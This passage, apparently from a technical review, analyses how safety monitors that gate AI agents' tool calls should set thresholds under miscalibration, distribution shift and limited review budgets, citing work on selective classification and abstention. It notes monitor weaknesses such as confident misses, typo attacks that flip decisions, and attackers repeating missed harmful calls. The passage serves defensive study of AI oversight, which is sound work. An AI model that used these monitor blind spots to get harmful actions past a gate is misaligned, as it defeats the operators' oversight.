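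With an ECE of 0.021, though, the same bound is 2.1 per call, which is more than the 1 per call from escalating everything. The bound is useful only if the ECE is below 0.01, which is also the allow threshold.

Other work on decisions and calibration has the same averaged form. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) studies a small language model that can hand a task to a larger one partway through its answer. Once the small model has finished reasoning, it should hand over if its probability of being right is below $q - \gamma/L$, where $q$ is the larger model's probability of being right, $\gamma$ is the cost of handing over and $L$ is the cost of a wrong answer. If the larger model is right 95% of the time and a wrong answer costs ten times as much as handing over, the threshold is 0.85. Shaikh proves that the expected extra cost, compared with the optimum, depends on how well calibrated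 the small model's probability is, and concludes that better calibration helps more than a cleverer routing rule. The bound on this extra cost shrinks with the square root of the number of labelled examples, so halving the bound takes four times as many examples.

Researchers have also looked for measures that bound decision loss and need fewer labels than the ECE. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) relates calibration error over intervals of scores to the loss that an order-preserving correction could remove. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) introduces a measure that bounds the loss for any decision rule and that operators can estimate at close to the best possible rate. These measures would be better to monitor than the ECE, but they can still be low when the monitor makes a small group of confident misses.

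### The threshold with the smallest worst-case regret

*Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) derives a threshold from a bound on the MCE or ECE. The paper considers two actions, treating a patient or not, which for a gate correspond to flagging a call for review or allowing it. Let $t$ be the threshold that would be right for perfectly calibrated scores and $\alpha$ the largest error the operator expects. A threshold's regret is how far its average payoff falls below that of the best threshold in hindsight. Rothblum and Yona choose the threshold with the smallest worst-case regret over all monitors and populations that satisfy the bound. This threshold depends only on $t$ and $\alpha$, so the operator needs to know nothing else about the monitor.

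If $\alpha$ bounds the MCE, the best threshold is

$$\hat t_{\text{MCE}} = \begin{cases} 0 & t \le \alpha/2 \\ 2t - \alpha & \alpha/2 \le t \le \alpha \\ t & \alpha \le t \le 1-\alpha \\ 2t - (1-\alpha) & 1-\alpha \le t \le 1-\alpha/2 \\ 1 & t \ge 1-\alpha/2. \end{cases}$$

If $\alpha$ bounds the ECE and the scores come in steps of $1/m$, it is

$$\hat t_{\text{ECE}} = \begin{cases} \max\{1/m,\; 1 + \alpha - \alpha/t\} & t < \alpha \\ t & \alpha \le t \le 1-\alpha \\ \min\{1,\; \alpha t/(1-t)\} & t > 1-\alpha. \end{cases}$$

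The proof first shows that very simple monitors can produce the largest regret, so there is no need to check every possible monitor. For the MCE, it is enough to consider monitors that give every case the same score, and for the ECE, monitors that use two scores. The proof merges all the cases that the two competing thresholds treat differently into one group with their average score, and merges the rest into a group with no error. This doesn't change the regret and cannot increase the ECE. Rothblum and Yona then write the largest possible regret as a formula in the chosen threshold and find the threshold that minimizes it.

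A flagging threshold of 0.05, for example, is right when the benefit of catching a harmful case is 19 times the loss from flagging a harmless one.

| Largest expected error $\alpha$ | Threshold if $\alpha$ bounds the MCE | Threshold if $\alpha$ bounds the ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.031 |
| 0.052 | 0.048 | 0.012 |
| 0.053 | 0.047 | lowest score |
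| 0.08 | 0.02 | lowest score |
| 0.10 | 0 | lowest score |

(The ECE column assumes that the scores come in very fine steps.)

Neither version changes until the error is as large as the threshold. After that, the MCE version falls to zero by the time the error has doubled, and the ECE version reaches its floor almost immediately. Neither version therefore adds a little caution for each additional point of error.

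The plateau comes from two opposite risks. With $\alpha = 0.04$, the monitor might score every case 0.05, just low enough not to be flagged, when the true rate of harm is 0.09. Failing to flag those cases loses 0.09 × 19 − 0.91 = 0.8 per case. The monitor might instead score every case slightly above 0.05 when the true rate is 0.01, and flagging those cases loses 0.99 − 0.01 × 19 = 0.8 per case. Lowering the threshold would reduce the first loss but increase the second, so 0.05 is the best compromise.

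Once $\alpha$ is above 0.05, the worst-case loss from a needless flag stops growing, because the true rate cannot fall below zero and the loss cannot exceed 1. The worst-case loss from failing to flag keeps growing, which favours a lower threshold. At $\alpha = 0.08$, the worst-case regret per case is 1.6 with a threshold of 0.05 and 1.0 with a threshold of 0.02. Thresholds below 0.02 do equally well in the worst case, and the formula gives the highest, least cautious threshold that achieves this result.

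For the ECE, the worst case is the more familiar problem of confident misses, a small group of cases that are all harmful but score at or below the threshold. Lowering the threshold hardly helps, because the worst case then moves to a lower score. At $\alpha = 0.052$, cutting the threshold from 0.05 to 0.012 reduces the worst-case regret only from 1.04 to 1.00. For larger errors, no threshold that leaves any scores unflagged can reduce the worst-case regret by more than 5%, and the only real protection is to flag everything. The steep drop in the formula therefore reflects a choice between options that are nearly equally bad.

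The tool-call gate has an allow threshold of 0.01, so its plateau ends at 0.01. The MCE version reaches zero at an error of 0.02, and the ECE version reaches its floor at about 0.0101. Most of the safety monitors tested on benchmarks had errors many times larger than these values, so in practice the rule either leaves this gate unchanged or escalates nearly every call.

### Why the two rules disagree

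With a threshold of 0.05 and an error of at most 0.04, the interval rule lowers the threshold to 0.01, while Rothblum and Yona's rule for the MCE leaves it at 0.05. The two rules therefore disagree about a call scored 0.03, whose true risk is between 0 and 0.07. Suppose a missed harmful call is a loss of 20 and a review is a loss of 1, which gives the threshold of 0.05. The interval rule escalates the call because allowing it could mean an expected loss of 1.4, while reviewing it always means a loss of 1. Rothblum and Yona's rule instead compares regret, which is how much worse a choice is than the best alternative. Allowing the call is at most 0.4 worse, when the true risk is 0.07, but reviewing it can be 1 worse, when the true risk is 0, so their rule allows the call.

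Minimizing expected cost gives the same decision as the regret rule here. If the operator thinks the true risk is as likely to be 0.01 as 0.05, the average is 0.03 and the expected cost of allowing the call is 0.6, so the gate should allow it, just as it would if the score were known to be right. Uncertainty about a probability doesn't by itself justify more caution when the errors are as likely to go one way as the other. An operator who still wants the interval rule needs a reason to expect the score to understate the risk, such as attackers looking for inputs that score too low.

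### The brain-injury experiment

Rothblum and Yona tested their thresholds on records of 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injury from two trials of the drug tirilazad. Of these patients, 23% died within six months. They fitted a logistic regression to predict death on 80% of the records and evaluated it on the rest. The model was well calibrated overall and had an AUC of about 0.8.

They first computed the two conservative thresholds from the model's actual test errors, over 100 random splits of the data. The ECE threshold did slightly better than the usual one, but the MCE threshold often made decisions worse because of the MCE's small-bin problem. Few patients had high predicted risks, so the largest calibration gap tended to be in that range, and the MCE threshold then overrode the model for low-risk patients, for whom its predictions were useful.

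Next they varied the size of the training set from 20% to 80% of the data and assumed errors of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. With little training data, the conservative threshold was better than the usual one. With more data, assuming a large error lost much of the model's benefit. The rule works only as well as the operator's guess at $\alpha$ for future patients.

Rothblum and Yona's last test comes closest to the case of a gate receiving unfamiliar inputs. They trained a model without data on which patients had suffered from hypoxia, a lack of oxygen, before or at admission. The model was much less calibrated for patients with hypoxia, and at some thresholds doctors would have done better to treat everyone or no one than to use it. The ECE rule with $\alpha = 0.2$ almost eliminated this harm.

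The result is weaker than it sounds. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the rule changes nothing for thresholds between 0.2 and 0.8. Below 0.17 it treats nearly everyone, and above 0.83 it treats no one. The test measures harm against these two policies, so a rule that ignores the model and switches to them at both ends of the scale is almost certain to remove the harm there. Ignoring the model may well be right when a monitor has stopped working, but an operator could decide to do that without the formula. The model had also seen patients with hypoxia in training, so the test covers a change in the mix of cases but not a new kind of case.

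In the published version, Rothblum and Yona (2023) present the same rule as a way to protect demographic subgroups, each with its own bound on miscalibration. A gate could similarly set a separate bound and threshold for each tool. It would then keep its usual threshold for a tool with many labelled calls and escalate nearly every call to a tool with few.

### When following the scores is the cautious choice

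All these rules take the size of the error as their input. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from averages that a decision-maker can rely on. Suppose the operators have checked that, for certain groups of scores, the mean score equals the observed frequency of harm. Many patterns of true risk fit those checks, so the operators choose the policy whose worst expected result across those patterns is best.

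If the operators have checked every score separately, only one pattern is possible, so the best policy is to follow the scores. If they have checked nothing, the best policy is to take the same safe action on every call. For the tool-call gate, that action is escalation, because its worst-case loss is 1, compared with 5 for blocking and 100 for allowing.

Between these extremes, suppose the operators have recalibrated the scores to be right on average within each of several bins. Kiyani and colleagues show that the best policy then treats every call in a bin as if it had the bin's mean risk. This is why the gate had to escalate the whole lowest bin of the tool-call table, and finer bins let it allow most of those calls. More labelled data therefore reduces escalation, as the original proposal intended, but it does so because operators learn which scores are safe, not because a single error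 number shrinks.

The same result can also lead to less escalation. If the operators know only that the average score over all traffic matches the overall rate of harm, the best policy ignores the scores and takes the same action for every call. In the table, 4.6% of all calls are harmful, so the gate escalates every call. If the overall rate were 0.5%, the gate would allow every call, because the average loss would be 0.5 for allowing a call and 1 for reviewing it. When harm is rare, a "conservative" policy with an unreliable monitor can therefore be equivalent to having no monitor. The policy protects the operator against the worst pattern of risk at a given rate of harm, but not against a rise in that rate.

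A monitor is decision calibrated if its mean score equals the rate of harm within each group of calls that receives the same action. For the gate, these groups are the calls it allows, the calls it escalates and the calls it blocks. Kiyani and colleagues' main theorem is that following the scores of such a monitor is the best policy, even for a maximally cautious operator. Further checks do not change this, so the extra caution disappears all at once when the monitor becomes decision calibrated.

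The expected loss from an action is linear in the probability of harm, so the total expected loss from allowing a given group of calls depends only on the group's average risk. Decision calibration ensures that this average equals the average score among the calls assigned each action. Following the scores therefore produces exactly the expected loss calculated from the scores, whatever the true risks of individual calls are. Any other policy has at least as high an expected loss if the scores are exactly right, so its worst case cannot be better than that of following the scores.

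For example, suppose the gate allows 1,000 calls scored 0.002 and 7,000 scored 0.006. The scores imply 2 + 42 = 44 harmful calls, but the first group actually contains 20 and the second 24. Both scores are wrong, the first by a factor of ten, yet the total is still 44 and the cost is 4,400, as predicted. If the operators knew about the first group, they could escalate it and lower the cost by 1,000. Without that knowledge, no other policy is safer. Decision calibration thus controls the total harm the gate lets through, but it doesn't identify the harmful calls that the monitor scored very low.

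The averages only need to be approximately right. If each group's gap, multiplied by the group's share of the traffic, is at most $\varepsilon$, then following the scores is at most $mL\varepsilon$ worse than the best policy in the worst case. Here $m$ is the number of actions and $L$ is the maximum rate at which any action's expected loss changes with the probability of harm. For the gate, $m = 3$ and $L = 100$, so if $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the shortfall is at most 0.3 per call.

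This is the most useful result so far for an operator with few labels, because checking decision calibration takes only a few averages. The most important of these is the rate of harm among allowed calls, which operators can measure with a random audit.

Kiyani and colleagues tested their cautious policy on two prediction tasks unrelated to safety. In one, a model predicts daily demand for hired bicycles and the decision-maker chooses how many staff to schedule. In the other, a model predicts house values and the decision-maker chooses how much to invest. They assumed only that the model's errors are uncorrelated with its predictions, a weaker property than decision calibration that squared-error training produces by itself.

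| Average utility | Following the forecast | Cautious policy |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycles, ordinary test data | 0.474 | 0.463 |
| Bicycles, worst case for following the forecast | 0.393 | 0.412 |
| Houses, ordinary test data | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Houses, worst case for following the forecast | 0.155 | 0.166 |

Caution lowered performance by 2% to 4% on ordinary data and raised it by 5% to 7% in the worst case. But the researchers computed the worst cases by assuming that the monitor's errors are uncorrelated with its scores, and an attacker need not keep them uncorrelated.

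### An example in which a range changes the decision

An example from another field shows all three possible responses to a doubtful score. TypeSafe AI's model Jev answers structured questions with probabilities instead of text. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) tested it on 365 true-or-false questions whose exact probability is known, such as whether an object drawn from a described collection is of a certain kind. Asked directly for the probability of a statement, Jev was off by 0.08 on average. Asked to choose between "True" and "False", it gave probabilities that were off by 0.24, mostly because those for "True" were too high.

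Porcedda's explanation is that Jev behaves as if it had a third answer, "uncertain", which the two-way question leaves out. The probability of "uncertain" is then split between "true" and "false" in proportion to their own probabilities. For example, if the probabilities are 0.400 for "true", 0.367 for "uncertain" and 0.233 for "false", removing "uncertain" raises "true" to 0.400/0.633 = 0.632.

Suppose a wrong decision carries a loss of 100 and passing the case to a person carries a loss of 45. Porcedda compares what an automated system should do given each version of the answer.

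| Probability that the statement is true | Cost of acting on "true" | Cost of acting on "false" | Cost of deferring | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.632, as Jev reports it | 36.8 | 63.2 | 45 | act on "true" |
| 0.400, after correction | 60.0 | 40.0 | 45 | act on "false" |
| 0.400 to 0.767, highest cost in the range | 60.0 | 76.7 | 45 | defer |

The last row applies the interval rule with different penalties. The probability of "true" ranges from 0.400, if all the uncertain probability counts as false, to 0.767, if all of it counts as true. Neither "true" nor "false" is safe across the whole range, so the system defers.

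Whether deferring is better than using the corrected probability depends on how good the correction is. Compared with acting on "false", deferring has an expected loss 5 higher if the true probability is 0.400, but 31.7 lower if it is 0.767. On the test questions, the correction halved the average error, from 0.24 to 0.12, though Porcedda fitted it to Jev's answers to the same questions. An average error of 0.12 is large when the system should defer only between 0.45 and 0.55, which favours using the range instead. However, the range was 0.29 wide on average, so a system that used it would defer often. It is also a set of plausible values, not a guaranteed bound, and the true probability lay outside it by 0.07 on average.

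### When a larger error should not mean more caution

The direction of a calibration error matters more than its size. In the example with 8,000 calls scored 0.006, only 8 calls were harmful, so the scores were too high by 0.005. Entering this error as $\varepsilon = 0.005$ would make the gate more cautious when the scores already overstated the danger. It would escalate all 8,000 calls at a cost of 8,000, whereas allowing them costs 800.

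The operator can easily repair the interval rule by keeping two bounds instead of one. Let $u$ be the most the true probability can exceed the score $p$, and $o$ the most it can fall below $p$. The gate allows a call when $p + u < 0.01$ and blocks it when $p - o > 0.80$. For the 8,000 calls, $u$ is zero, so the gate allows them.

Scores that overstate harm are a reason to escalate less near the lower threshold, but more near the upper one. In the highest bin of the tool-call table, the mean score is 0.90, but only 60% of the calls are harmful. With $o = 0.30$, the gate never blocks, and it sends the bin's 100 calls to a reviewer, for a total loss of 100. Blocking them all would bring the loss to 200, because 40 of them are harmless.

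Rothblum and Yona's formulas use the size of the calibration error but not its direction, so they can move a threshold the wrong way. Rothblum and Yona mention the Framingham score, which overestimated heart disease risk in British patients so much that, at thresholds of about 20% and above, using it was worse than not using it. With a threshold of 0.20 and an MCE of 0.25, the formula would lower the threshold to 0.15, and a doctor who followed it would treat even more patients whose risk the score had overestimated.

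When a monitor's bias is known and its scores still rank cases correctly, recalibrating the scores is a better fix than widening the margin. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) checks whether the ranking has held by testing hazard-predicting models at two thresholds, one chosen before further training and one re-tuned afterwards on cases with known outcomes. If training has raised a model's scores without changing their order, its decisions are worse only at the old threshold.

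Monitor B in the first section, an extreme case, scored every harmful call 0.04 and every harmless one 0.01. A bound that covered its errors would have to be 0.96, so the interval rule would escalate all 1,000 calls. With a few labels, the operators could map 0.04 to 1 and 0.01 to 0, and the gate would block the 20 harmful calls and allow the other 980 without any reviews.

The right $\varepsilon$ for the interval rule is therefore the uncertainty that remains after recalibration. In the earlier audit of the 8,000 calls scored 0.006, all 400 labeled calls were harmless, which gave an upper bound of 0.75% on the group's rate of harmful calls. This is below the allow threshold of 1%, so the gate can allow the group regardless of the original scores. If the audit had found any harmful calls, the upper bound would have been 1.2% or more, and the gate would have had to escalate all 8,000 until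 there were more labels.

Operators need stronger evidence to loosen a gate than to tighten it. An outdated correction to a monitor that scores too low causes unnecessary reviews, each a loss of 1, while an outdated correction to one that scores too high lets harmful calls through, each a loss of 100. It therefore makes sense to tighten the gate based on the best estimate of the bias, but to loosen it only when the upper bound on the corrected risk is below the threshold. That bound has to come from recent traffic, because a monitor that overestimated the risk of last month's calls may underestimate the risk of a new kind of attack.

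## Choosing which inputs to escalate when the data have shifted

Moving the thresholds changes how many calls a gate escalates. But if reviewers have time for only 300 of 10,000 calls a day, that number is fixed, and the remaining choice is which 300 to escalate. Research on selective classification, where a model decides some cases and passes on the rest, is about this choice.

### Ranking cases by their risk of error

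A selective classifier needs a score that ranks cases by how likely the model is to be wrong, and a threshold on that score. The threshold sets the automation rate, the share of cases that don't go to a reviewer. For a monitor that answers "harmful" or "harmless", the usual score is its confidence, the probability it gives to its verdict. If the monitor gives a call a 0.02 probability of being harmful, its verdict is "harmless" with a confidence of 0.98.

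The table lists ten tool calls in order of confidence. The last column gives the error rate if the gate decides that call and every call above it, and escalates the rest.

| Call | Score for harm | Verdict | Truth | Confidence | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | harmless | harmless | 0.99 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.02 | harmless | harmful | 0.98 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.96 | harmful | harmful | 0.96 | 33% |
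| 4 | 0.06 | harmless | harmless | 0.94 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.08 | harmless | harmless | 0.92 | 20% |
| 6 | 0.85 | harmful | harmful | 0.85 | 17% |
| 7 | 0.20 | harmless | harmless | 0.80 | 14% |
| 8 | 0.30 | harmless | harmful | 0.70 | 25% |
| 9 | 0.65 | harmful | harmless | 0.65 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.45 | harmless | harmless | 0.55 | 30% |

Plotting the error rate against the automation rate gives the risk-coverage curve. If the gate decides all ten calls, 30% of its decisions are wrong. Escalating the last three cuts this to 14%. The remaining error is call 2, a confident miss, and the gate would have to escalate nine of the ten calls to remove it.

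A perfect ranking would put the seven correct verdicts first, so the error rate would stay at zero up to an automation rate of 70%. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) calls the distance from this ideal the selective classification gap. The paper attributes the gap to outcomes that the input does not determine, a model too weak to learn the pattern, cases ranked in the wrong order, small samples, and other causes, including distribution shift. Call 2 may be bad luck. If one in fifty calls like it is harmful, no ranking could have singled it out.

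### Why rescaling the scores selects the same cases

Temperature scaling divides a score's log-odds $z$ by a temperature $T$. The confidence in the verdict becomes

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-|z|/T}},$$

which rises with $|z|$ for every positive $T$, so the order of the cases cannot change. At a temperature of 2, calls 8, 9 and 10 have confidences of 0.60, 0.58 and 0.53 and are still the last three. An operator with a budget of three reviews escalates the same calls as before, however much the calibration has improved. With a fixed threshold the number of reviews does change. If the gate escalates whenever confidence is below 0.75, it escalates three calls before scaling and five after.

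*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) reports the same result for a model that marks blood vessels in photographs of the retina, pixel by pixel. The system predicts each image several times and escalates the pixels where the predictions disagree most. Maganti compared two ways of varying the predictions: switching off random parts of the network, and flipping or rotating the image. Their AUCs for detecting wrong pixels were 0.722 and 0.881. Temperature scaling changed neither AUC, but it raised the ECE slightly, from 0.035 to 0.043 and 0.039. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a real improvement in calibration would do, and the formula is better evidence for that.

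Changing the ranking made a large difference. With a quarter of each image's pixels passed on, the error rate on the remaining pixels fell from 6.6% to 3.8% under the first method and from 6.4% to 1.3% under the second.

One limit of the invariance that matters for a safety gate is that confidence treats a missed harmful call and a needless block as equally bad. With the weights used earlier (100 for a miss, 5 for a needless block), the calls most worth reviewing are those where even the better automatic action has a high expected loss, $\min(100p,\, 5(1-p))$. This loss peaks at a score of 0.048, whereas confidence is lowest at 0.5. On the raw scores, the three calls to review are 4, 5 and 7. At a temperature of 2 they are 1, 2 and 4, which include the confident miss. If the monitor really was overconfident by that much, recalibration has improved the choice of calls to review. Correcting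 for a new rate of harm adds the same amount to every call's log-odds, so it can also change which calls are closest to the peak.

With three or more possible answers, temperature scaling can reorder cases even when they are ranked by plain confidence. Suppose one case has probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another has 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. The first has the higher top probability, but scaling at a temperature of 0.5 raises it only to 0.51, while the second's rises to 0.63. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) found that temperature scaling changed how many requests Laya, the open model from Nandakishore's failed gate, decided alone. Under one of their threshold rules, the number rose from 180 to 277 of 1,000 English requests. Rabanser and Papernot cite earlier studies that disagree about whether calibration helps or harms selective classification, and both outcomes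 are possible when scaling can reorder cases.

A correction that uses the input as well as the score can separate inputs that have the same score. In the earlier example of calls scored 0.02, web requests were never harmful and one deletion in ten was. A correction based on the score alone must give both the same probability, but one that also uses the type of call gives them 0 and 0.10. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, only calibrators that also used the input meaningfully improved the order.

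### Rankings on shifted inputs

A model's scores can still rank inputs well after a shift in the data makes its probabilities unreliable. In Biswas's tests, the Qwen judge still usually ranked hidden instructions above harmless documents, but ProtectAI's detector did worse than guessing. Maganti's error ranking kept an AUC above 0.83 on two other collections of retinal photographs, although the vessel maps became less accurate.

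Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, set out a framework for judging a selector by its error rate and automation rate on shifted inputs. They count three sources of error together: ordinary mistakes on familiar inputs, inputs whose true class is not among the model's options, and familiar classes in an unfamiliar form. For a monitor that answers only "harmful" or "harmless", a new kind of attack belongs to the last group, because "harmful" is still the right answer.

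The framework also explains why detecting unfamiliar inputs isn't enough. Even a perfect detector would miss every mistake the monitor makes on familiar inputs, and it would escalate unfamiliar inputs that the monitor judged correctly.

Liang and colleagues recommend ranking cases by the margin between the two largest logits, the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. They report that margins were more reliable than probability-based scores across a range of classifiers, including under moderate shift. Using margins doesn't help a yes-or-no monitor, because with two logits, confidence depends only on the margin and both scores give the same ranking.

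A selector needs other information to do better, and *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) takes it from the model's internal features. The method starts from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about choosing between two hypotheses. Let $p_c(x)$ be the density of inputs that the model gets right and $p_w(x)$ the density of those it gets wrong. Among all rules that escalate the same share of correct verdicts, accepting the inputs with the highest ratio $p_c(x)/p_w(x)$ lets through the fewest wrong verdicts.

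Nobody knows these densities, so Heng and Soh estimate their ratio from distances. One of their scores is $\log(v/u)$, where $u$ is the distance from a new input to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among training cases the model got right, and $v$ is the distance to its $k$-th nearest among those it got wrong. If $u$ is 2 and $v$ is 4, the score is 0.69, and the gate should accept the verdict. If the distances are swapped, the score is −0.69. A second score fits bell-shaped distributions to the two groups, and a third adds a distance score to a confidence score. In tests on image and text tasks, mostly with inputs in an unfamiliar form, their selectors consistently outperformed existing ones.

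In this theory, confidence is an optimal score if it equals the true chance of being right for every input. This is a much stronger condition than an ECE of zero. Monitor A had an ECE of zero, but it could not rank calls because it scored them all 0.02.

The distance ratio has two weaknesses in a safety gate. First, it needs examples of the monitor's mistakes, and operators have few labels for confident misses. Second, an input far from all the training data can have two nearly equal distances. If both are 200, the score is 0, which falls between the scores of the two familiar inputs above, so the gate might accept the monitor's verdict on this unfamiliar input.

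### When stricter thresholds increase the error rate

Operators usually assume that a stricter threshold makes the remaining decisions more accurate. In the ten-call table, going from seven automatic decisions to two raises the error rate from 14% to 50%. With so few calls this could be chance, but Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, shows that it can also happen systematically, and gives two conditions to check on held-out data before relying on a gate:

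- **Rank alignment:** a case with higher confidence is at least as likely to be right as one with lower confidence.
- **No inversion zones:** for any two confidence levels, the cases between them are no more accurate on average than the cases above the higher one.

The second condition holds exactly when raising the threshold never lowers accuracy among accepted cases. The first condition implies the second, and operators can check it roughly with a rank correlation. As Doku says, the conditions require little more than that confidence means what it should. The study's account of why the conditions fail is more useful.

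Doku distinguishes structural uncertainty, where the model has seen too few cases of a kind, from contextual uncertainty, where something has changed that the model cannot observe. An agent's first use of a tool creates structural uncertainty. The uncertainty is contextual if the agent has made thousands of deletions on a private copy and now works on a shared server, but the monitor cannot tell. A count of past cases would flag the new tool but not the deletions on the shared server.

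Doku tested this on 100,000 film ratings from MovieLens. A model predicted each rating, and its confidence was the number of earlier ratings for the film or user. The table shows the typical error, in stars, of the predictions that remained after the least confident ones were set aside.

| Share set aside | New users, by count | Later ratings, by count | Later ratings, by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
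| 0% | 1.057 | 1.027 | 1.024 |
| 10% | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.008 |
| 25% | 1.012 | 1.035 | 1.001 |

For new users, the error fell each time Doku set aside more predictions. For later ratings, setting aside a quarter of the predictions left a larger error than keeping them all, and the error rose as often as it did when Doku removed predictions at random. Training five models and setting aside the cases they disagreed on worked better, and the error rose only once, slightly.

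Doku also trained a classifier to predict which ratings the model would get badly wrong. Its AUC was 0.71 on the training data and about 0.62 after each of three kinds of shift. Any selector that learns from past mistakes, including Heng and Soh's, may also get worse when the data shift.

A gate can pass both checks and still decide too few cases to be useful. Doku's model for assigning 10,000 hospital stays to care pathways had no inversions, and its accuracy rose from 23% in the lowest of five confidence zones to 94% in the highest. But at a threshold that gave 86% accuracy, it decided only 8% of the stays. The checks also count all errors equally, so testing a safety gate requires repeating them with only missed harm counted as an error.

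### How much shift a threshold can absorb

A gate can miss its accuracy target even when the monitor's calibration error is low. Brom and Weigang tested this with Jev, the model from Porcedda's study, on requests to a voice assistant in 52 language versions. Jev picked the user's intention from five options. They chose a threshold on English requests so that at least 95% of the accepted answers would be right, then applied it to a separate set of requests in the other 51 versions. The accepted answers met the 95% target in 8 of those 51, although Jev's ECE was between 0.009 and 0.030 in every version.

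The explanation is slack, Brom and Weigang's term for the amount by which accuracy among accepted cases exceeds the target. In English, that accuracy was 96.2% and the target was 95%, so the slack was 1.2 points. Accuracy among accepted cases met the target in every version where Jev lost at most 1.1 points of accuracy, and missed it in every version where Jev lost 1.2 or more.

Perfect calibration would not have prevented this. Suppose the confidences are perfectly calibrated in both English and another language. Of 1,000 English requests, 900 have a confidence of 0.99 and 100 have a confidence of 0.70. If the gate accepts all of them, 96.1% are right. Of 1,000 requests in the other language, 800 have a confidence of 0.99 and 200 have 0.70, so only 93.2% are right. Accuracy is lower because the other language has more hard requests and the threshold is too low to keep them out.

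This failure affects gates designed to meet an average error rate. A gate whose threshold is derived from costs would still make the right decision on each request, because a confidence of 0.70 means the same thing in both languages. It would escalate more requests if 0.70 was below its threshold. Low calibration error on the new traffic is therefore useful, but it does not show that an old error rate will hold.

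The slack in the 95% promise can disappear quickly. Ordinary typing errors lowered Jev's accuracy by between 0.7 and 2.2 points on average and broke the promise in 9 of 12 test conditions. Deliberately chosen errors do more damage. Brom and Weigang searched for the most damaging typo in each of 200 Portuguese requests to a version of Laya trained for the task, and a single typo changed the decision in 27.5% of them. The decisions that such typos could change had a median confidence of 0.9999 beforehand, so high confidence on the clean text did not show which ones were fragile.

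Operators can create more slack by setting a stricter threshold, which sends more requests to review, or they can choose a new threshold using labelled cases from the new traffic. For the released version of Laya, thresholds chosen separately for each language using a confidence bound met the guarantee in 35 of the 51 language versions. But with those thresholds, the gate handled only 45 of every 1,000 requests without review in the median version.

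### Abstaining where the training data say nothing

All these methods need the new cases to resemble labelled ones in some useful way. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, prove a guarantee for new inputs of any kind, including inputs from an attacker who knows the classifier. Their setting, PQ learning, takes its name from the distribution $P$ of the training inputs and the distribution $Q$ of the new ones. The learner gets labelled cases from $P$ and unlabelled cases from $Q$. It returns a classifier and a set of inputs on which to abstain, such that with high probability

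$$\Pr_P[\text{abstains}] + \Pr_Q[\text{decides and is wrong}] \le \varepsilon.$$

So it rarely abstains on the old traffic, and it rarely makes an unreviewed mistake on the new traffic.

The Rejectron algorithm first trains a classifier in the ordinary way. It then searches for a second classifier that agrees with the first on the training cases but disagrees on many of the new ones, and abstains wherever the two disagree. It repeats the search until it finds no more such classifiers.

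Suppose every labelled call deletes either fewer than 10 files and is harmless, or more than 1,000 and is harmful. The monitor learns a cut-off of 500 files, but a cut-off of 20 would fit the labels equally well. If many new calls delete between 20 and 500 files, the algorithm escalates them. This adds no reviews on traffic like the labelled calls, none of which fall in that range. The guarantee holds because the true rule also fits the training labels. If the monitor were wrong about many of the calls it decides, the true rule would disagree with it on those calls, and the search for rival rules should have found it.

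The unlabelled cases are essential. An attacker who finds one harmful call that the monitor misses can send it a thousand times. Each copy may look ordinary, so a score computed from one call at a time may miss it, but the thousand copies form a visible cluster in the unlabelled batch. In a small demonstration, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten lower-case letters and tested it on a mix of lower-case and capital letters. A simple variant of the method abstained mostly on the capitals.

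The guarantee relies on strong assumptions. The definition of harm must stay the same, and the true rule must belong to a known class with a bounded VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible combination. For VC dimension $d$ and $n$ cases of each kind, $\varepsilon$ is roughly $\sqrt{d/n}$, compared with $d/n$ for ordinary learning without shift. With $d = 10$ and $n = 100{,}000$, ignoring constants and logarithms, $\varepsilon$ is 1% instead of 0.01%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this slower rate in their setting. If even the best rule in the class gets a share $\eta$ of the labels wrong, no algorithm can guarantee less than about $\sqrt{\eta}$. For 1% wrong labels, this limit is about 10%, far too high for a gate with an allow threshold of 0.01. A large neural network can also fit the same labels in so many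 ways that the rival fits would disagree on almost all other inputs.

The guarantee limits the abstention rate on the new traffic only indirectly. That rate is at most the rate on the old traffic plus the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of inputs. If 30% of the new calls are unlike anything in training, the gate may have to escalate that entire 30%, and if all the new calls are, it may escalate every call.

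Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, put a price on abstention. Their method abstains so as to minimise the worst loss under any rule that fits the training labels. If a wrong decision costs 1 and abstaining costs $\alpha$, the expected loss per case is at most

$$\alpha \cdot \text{TV}(P,Q) + \frac{2d\log_2 3n}{n}.$$

Suppose every wrong decision is as bad as 100 reviews, so $\alpha = 0.01$. With a distance of 0.3 and the same $d$ and $n$ as before, the bound is 0.003 + 0.0036 = 0.0066 per call. Even with 100,000 noise-free labels, that is only about a third less than the 0.01 per call from escalating every call.

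A larger share of a familiar kind of call doesn't have to cause abstentions. In the earlier example, deletions rose from 20% to 50% of calls with the same score. The distance is 0.3, but no kind of call became more than 2.5 times as common, so a refined version of the bound drops the abstention term and multiplies the learning error by 2.5 instead.

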